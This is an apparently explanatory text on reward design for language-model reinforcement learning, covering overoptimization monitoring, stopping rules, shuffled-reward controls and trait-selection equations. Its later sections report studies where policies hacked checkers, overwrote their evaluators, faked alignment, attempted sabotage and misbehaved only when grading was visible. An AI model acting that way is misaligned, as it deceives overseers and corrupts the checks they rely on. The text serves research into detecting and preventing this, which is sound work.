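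### Can any fixed reward last?

Some researchers conclude from results like these that no fixed reward can stay valid as models become more capable. They argue that every practical reward differs somewhere from what the designer wants, and that a more capable policy will eventually find the difference because it searches more of the possible responses. Aouad and colleagues summarize a result by Skalse and colleagues that supports the first part: apart from trivial cases, a reward that no policy could exploit would have to rank all policies in the same order as the intended reward. Helff's puzzles offer some support for the second part, since models used the shortcut more after longer training and when they reasoned for longer.

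A reward only has to rank the policies that one training run can reach. A checker that compares whole numbers with a correct answer key doesn't become easier to fool as the policy gets better at arithmetic. It stays valid because it only compares numbers, but it still gives full reward to solution C, and it works only while the policy can't reach the answer key or the checking program. With a learned reward model, the designer can stop training well before the peak of the overoptimization curve and retrain the reward model before continuing. Stopping in time depends on noticing that the reward model's scores no longer track actual quality, which can't be detected from those scores alone.

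So a designer should treat every test of a reward as valid for only a limited range of policies, though the argument doesn't justify abandoning fixed rewards. The designer has to use measurements taken during the training run to determine how wide that range is.

### A monitoring routine

The most important measurement is a second score that is not used in the reward. At regular intervals, the designer samples new responses to problems outside the training set and grades them against trusted answers, or by hand where none exist. Using another judge to grade them is a weaker substitute. In one analysis that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. In another study, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge meant to evaluate them. If a judge is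 the only option, it should at least come from a different model family.

The designer should also re-estimate the scorer's error rates, using the method described earlier for a new checker. Watching only the share of accepted responses that are wrong isn't enough. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 6,000 of 10,000 responses. Suppose it accepts 8,000 later in training, and people again find 4 mistakes among 200 accepted responses and 40 right answers among 200 rejected ones.

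| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses among those accepted | 2% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| False-negative rate | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| J | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The checker now accepts wrong responses two and a half times as often, but neither the first row nor J shows this increase. The false-positive rate rose because fewer wrong responses remain and the checker accepts a larger share of them.

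The designer should set a stopping rule before the run starts, when nobody is yet attached to the result. A reasonable rule is to stop if, at two checks in a row, the training reward has risen while the independent score has fallen below its best value by more than chance would explain. At around 60% accuracy, two checks that each use a fresh set of 400 problems can easily differ by 7 points by chance. With 1,600 problems per check, the figure is about 3.5 points. Using the same problems each time usually narrows the margin. After stopping, the designer goes back to the saved version with the best independent score and tests it on problems that were not used to choose it, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

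A check that finds no tampering doesn't show that the policy won't tamper later. In experiments where the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, early attempts failed and became rarer, but they later returned and succeeded. Finding and fixing a fault in the checker is also better than correcting the reward occasionally, which may be too weak to continue the run safely. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with an exact one at every tenth step, policies that would have stopped improving kept learning, but more slowly. Preventing a full collapse took an exact check at every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger word.

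Finally, every change to the reward belongs in a log, including a new version of a judge or its prompt, with the reason and the effect on the saved responses. For the tutoring program, part of it might look like this:

| Step | Change | Reason | Average score of the saved responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Checker accepts number words | It rejected "six pounds" | 0.61 before, 0.66 after |
| 900 | Penalty of 0.001 per token | Solutions had doubled in length | 0.66 before, 0.41 after |
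| 1,300 | Penalty removed | Solutions had begun to skip the discount | 0.41 before, 0.66 after |

Without the last column, the drop at step 900 would look like a failing policy, and the jump at step 1,300 like a breakthrough.

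## Judging whether the reward taught what was intended

Even if the policy's score on independent problems has risen throughout training, and no check has shown the reward diverging from that score, the reward may not be the reason for the improvement. Training may have strengthened habits the policy already had, the policy may have seen the test problems before, or it may have learned only to write answers in a form the checker accepts. It may also have learned something that the test doesn't measure.

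### Gains from a random reward

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500, even though a random reward contains no information about which solutions are right and so shouldn't teach a model any mathematics. Chuyifei Zhang, who ran the experiment on leaky Python tests, attributes those gains to a bias in GRPO's clipping.

The clipping formula shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose a coin toss gives each solution an advantage of +1 or −1. While a token's probability ratio ρ stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the effects of the positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1 + ε, clipping removes the effect of a positive advantage, but a negative one still lowers the token's probability. Below 1 − ε, only a positive advantage has an effect, and it raises the probability.

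With ε at 0.2, a token that started with a probability of 5% is corrected downward if it rises above 6% and upward if it falls below 4%. A token that started at 90% is corrected upward if it falls below 72%, but never downward, because that correction would begin at 108%. Rewards assigned by coin toss can therefore make the policy's favourite choices more likely. Accuracy rises if those choices are usually right, as they might be for a model that already knows a good method but doesn't always use it. A model whose favourite choices are not usually right would gain nothing, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

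The other common explanation is *contamination*, where the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the model's earlier training data. A contaminated model may have partly memorized a solution, and training that strengthens its most likely responses can make it more likely to produce that solution. Zhang cites work by Wu and colleagues, also from 2025, that lists contamination, unequal computing budgets, and extra attempts at each problem as reasons why published gains are too large.

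### Controls for a training run

A designer can add a run with random rewards to measure how much of a gain is unrelated to the reward. One way is to shuffle the real rewards among the solutions in each group. Each group's mean and standard deviation stay the same, so the advantages are as large as before but no longer depend on which solutions are right. The table gives invented results for two model families, on an old public benchmark and on problems written after both models' training data ended.

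| Training | First family, old benchmark | First family, new problems | Second family, old benchmark | Second family, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| Shuffled rewards | 64% | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Real rewards | 70% | 38% | 39% | 30% |

A designer who tested only the first family on the old benchmark, without the shuffled run, would report a gain of 20 points. Shuffled rewards account for 14 of those points. The gain from shuffled rewards almost vanishes on new problems, which suggests contamination, because stronger habits should have helped on new problems too. Real rewards beat shuffled ones by 6 to 9 points in every column. This difference is a better estimate of what the reward taught, though the two effects may not simply add up.

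A recently published problem may be an old one in different words, so generating variants is safer. If the pens problem becomes 15 pens with 20% off, the answer is £8. A policy that has memorized "6" will fail, and so will one that leaves out the discount and answers £10. New problems may also be harder or easier than old ones, so the untrained model has to attempt them as well.

Equal computing time matters most when a method samples extra text, as VinePPO does. A fair baseline would use the same time to sample more solutions or make more updates. The number of attempts at test time must match too. A policy that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four attempts 76% of the time, without any further learning. Both runs also need the same program for extracting answers, since Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH dataset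 by up to 10 points.

Repeated runs with different random seeds can reveal outcomes that a single run would miss. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite the program that ran its tests. Without earlier training on such tricks, the policy learned to do this in two of eight runs. If a quarter of all runs go wrong this way, the chance of seeing no sign of the problem is 75% with one run, 42% with three, and 6% with ten.

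Zhang's own experiment shows why a second model family is worth testing. The main finding, that leaky tests did no meaningful damage to average ability, held in all three families, but a secondary finding did not. The first family improved less on the kinds of task with the leakiest tests when those tests supplied the reward. Another family showed signs of the opposite, and the third had too little data to settle it. Zhang had written down the plan for both replications before collecting their data, which made the disagreement harder to explain away.

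### Checking the working behind right answers

None of these controls distinguishes solution C from solutions A and D, although only A and D show that the policy has learned the method. Once the checker accepts number words, it marks all three final answers correct, so making any of these solutions more common raises answer accuracy by the same amount.

Suppose that before training, the policy writes each of the four solutions a quarter of the time. The table compares two invented outcomes of training. Trace error, which Uesato and colleagues measured, is the share of right answers with a mistake in the working.

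| | A | B | C | D | Answer accuracy | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 33% |
| After training, first policy | 28% | 16% | 28% | 28% | 84% | 33% |
| After training, second policy | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% | 84% | 19% |

Both policies gained nine points of accuracy. The first makes fewer mistakes that change the answer, but a third of its correct answers still come from flawed reasoning. The second has mostly replaced such answers with ones reached by sound reasoning.

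To run this check, the designer samples right answers from before and after training, mixes them, and asks people to mark the working without telling them which is which. A judge can do more of the marking if people verify a sample, provided it didn't also supply the reward. Both sets of answers should come from the same problems. Otherwise, a better policy's trace error could rise even if its reasoning had improved on every problem, because it also solves harder problems, where lucky answers are more common. Invalid working is good evidence that the right answer was luck or came from somewhere else, but valid working doesn't prove that the model reasoned that way internally.

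### Finding out which ability improved

A policy can also gain accuracy by improving at only one part of the task. With the digits-only checker, accuracy on the four solutions starts at 50%. If the policy learns to write D's answer as a numeral, accuracy rises to 75% without any change in its arithmetic.

Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, separated such effects in agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Reinforcement learning had raised their scores by up to 32 points. Selvendran divided each agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. The trained and untrained versions then worked on the same question together, and Selvendran tried all 16 ways of dividing the roles between them. Selvendran used Shapley values to calculate each role's share of the total gain.

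Query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already wrote well-formed answers, more of the gain came from answer extraction and less from reasoning. Smaller base models gained mainly from reasoning and search decisions that worked together. A developer who saw only the total gain might have concluded that training taught the agents to search better. The method suits tasks with clearly separate roles and would be harder to apply to one long chain of thought.

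### What studies of step credit leave out

Methods that divide the reward among steps need a further control because they usually make other changes too. A new reward model, extra samples or a different way of normalizing scores could each explain a gain. A designer can shuffle the step credits within each solution, which keeps their total the same but gives them to the wrong steps. If the policy learns just as well, the gain didn't come from crediting the right steps.

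Published studies don't always report even simpler controls. Chenchen Zhang found such gaps when auditing 42 papers on credit assignment for a survey. Zhang checked whether each study gave the methods it compared equal computing budgets, removed parts of its own method to see which mattered, and reported the extra resources the method needed and the uncertainty of the results. Zhang doesn't rank the methods, because the experiments differ too much. The papers aren't a random sample of the field, so the audit's figures describe only those 42.

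Zhang also lists a minimum control for each of six difficulties in assigning credit. The most common difficulty, which 32 of the 42 methods try to address, is that nobody can directly verify the intermediate steps. The control is to compare the step scores with the results of runs replayed from a restored state. Nineteen methods address tasks that are hard to replay exactly, and their papers should state what was restored before each replay. These are counts of methods presented as addressing each difficulty, and they don't measure how many papers ran the control.

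### Misbehaviour in tasks that look graded

A reward can teach the intended skill but damage others. Gupta and Joshi report that after Llama-3.2-3B was trained on mathematics with uncorrected checker errors, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Ordinary tests of other subjects can reveal such a loss. It is harder to find out whether a model that learned to cheat its checker will misbehave in other situations.

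Anthropic studied this in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed or impossible tasks. The model learned to exploit them and did the same in other tests, including a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face a month earlier.

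The model behaved no worse than the ordinary version when nothing suggested hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with serious crimes or to escape its developer's control. But it would do such things when the researchers told it its work would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

A designer can test for this pattern by giving the policy each task with and without signs of grading, both before and after training. Suppose the policy misbehaves in 2% of tasks with those signs and 1% of tasks without them before training, and in 30% and 1% afterward. Training has then added 28 percentage points of misbehaviour that depends on the signs. A test suite in which every task looks like ordinary use would miss this increase.

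Obvious tests can also exaggerate how badly a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what an evaluation is testing and that respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observations from real use and AI agents that search for ways to provoke misbehaviour, because each method misses things the others can catch.

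### When reward hacking spreads further

An earlier study at Anthropic had a more worrying result. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward hacking, either by training it on synthetic documents or through its prompt. They then trained it on some of the coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to hack the tests, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals, and attempt sabotage, even in the code for the study itself. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers report that the wider misbehaviour started at the exact point where the model learned to hack.

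Safety training on chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. A designer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved. Outside Anthropic, a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect with its own training set-up. The title of its report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, indicates that it partly succeeded.

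The difference between the two Anthropic results may come from whether the model treated hacking as wrong. MacDiarmid and Wright's group found that presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training stopped the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack. Astral Codex Ten points to a similar result from earlier work by Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious unless the user had asked for the code for a security class. A model that hacks an impossible task may likewise treat the hack as a way to get past a broken exercise. This explanation has the best support, because the researchers changed the framing and the behaviour changed too.

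The starting points also differ. MacDiarmid and Wright's group began with a pretrained model that had not yet had the training that gives Claude its usual character. If Qi's model already had that character, it may have guided the model's behavior when nothing appeared to be graded. The synthetic documents could matter too, because a model that learns about hacking from texts that describe it as misconduct may also learn what else people who commit misconduct do.

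A third possible explanation is the range of training environments. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model and proposes that more varied training favours policies that reason about how to get reward over those that simply repeat behaviour that has earned it. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, including those where a trick learned elsewhere fails. A policy trained this way would misbehave mainly where it saw a grader, as Qi's model did. No experiment on a real language model has yet linked this idea to the contrast between the two studies.

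The two results may also be more consistent than they seem. In both, the model behaved well in some settings and badly in others, and agent tasks with files, tools and a clear goal may look more like graded tasks than chats do. Researchers could settle much of this by training from both starting points, with and without the synthetic documents, and then running the same chat and agent tests on each resulting model, with and without signs of grading.

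Such tests measure behaviour, and two models can behave alike for different reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. Similarly, a policy whose training problems all had a 25% discount might learn to take off a quarter whatever discount the question gave. Testing it on problems with a different discount would reveal this.

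Højmark and colleagues apply this idea to reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. For example, a designer could train one copy of a tutoring policy on documents stating that graders prefer short explanations, and another on documents stating that graders prefer long ones. If the two copies answer the same request from a pupil with explanations of different lengths, they are responding to the supposed grader as well as to the pupil.

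### Tracing which traits training selects

Catching an unwanted trait while it is spreading is better than finding it in the finished model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes how traits spread in what it calls the behavioural selection model. On this account, a pattern in the model's reasoning becomes more common to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces, and its final frequency also depends on how likely it was at the start. The account predicts whether a pattern will become more or less common, but not by how much.

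Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a formal framework meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards. The team, which includes Qi and researchers from OpenAI and Redwood Research, reports verifying the framework on several training set-ups and models.

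Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a separate study from Cambridge, derive an equation for how a trait changes in one update. Give each response a trait score $s$, for example 1 if it leaves out the discount and 0 otherwise. Let $\omega$ be the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average trait level after the update is the old average of $\omega s$, and $\omega$ itself averages 1, so the change in the trait level $T$ is

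$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A trait spreads if the responses that have it become more probable, even if the trait did not help to earn the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*. The equation has a second term if the update changes how the same response scores on the trait, as can happen when the trait is a pattern in the model's internal activity.

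In the table of two trained policies, C is the only solution that leaves out the discount. The first policy raised C from 25% to 28%, so $\omega$ is 1.12 for C and the covariance is 0.28 − 0.25 = +0.03. The second policy lowered C to 16%, so the covariance is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. Accuracy rose by the same amount under both policies, but the omission became more common under the first and less common under the second.

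Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice sums whose prompts contained a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied the share of correct suggestions from 10% to 90%, with three runs per setting, and measured how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model on 512 separate questions. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change. When at least half of the training suggestions were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion. Copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, which is probably more than the small model could get by doing the arithmetic itself.

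The match is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds, because $\omega$ comes from comparing the model before and after the update. The equation describes what changed but not why, since the same covariance could come from the reward, from clipping or from chance. It also cannot measure traits that never appear in the samples. A few long responses can dominate any estimate. If an update raises the probability of each of 20,000 tokens by 0.1%, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of nearly 500 million.

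To narrow down the cause, a designer can calculate the covariance between the trait and each part of the reward. In the earlier version of the pens reward, the checker gives 1 for a right answer and a penalty subtracts 0.001 per token. Across the four solutions, the covariance with leaving out the discount is 0.0625 for the checker's score and 0.0325 for the penalty. These add up to 0.095, the covariance for the whole reward, so the penalty accounts for about a third of the pressure towards leaving out the discount.

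This calculation shows what the reward favours within one group of solutions, but not what the policy will do, because updating the policy on one solution also changes the probability of others that share its wording. Retraining without the penalty, on the same problems and with several seeds, would show how much of the omission the penalty caused.

A model can also keep a trait after it stops showing the behaviour. Chuyifei Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training with a correct reward reduced a model's hacking to 3% but did not remove its learned ability to hack. A designer who repairs the pens reward should therefore test the new policy under conditions that used to reward the omission, such as a strict length limit.
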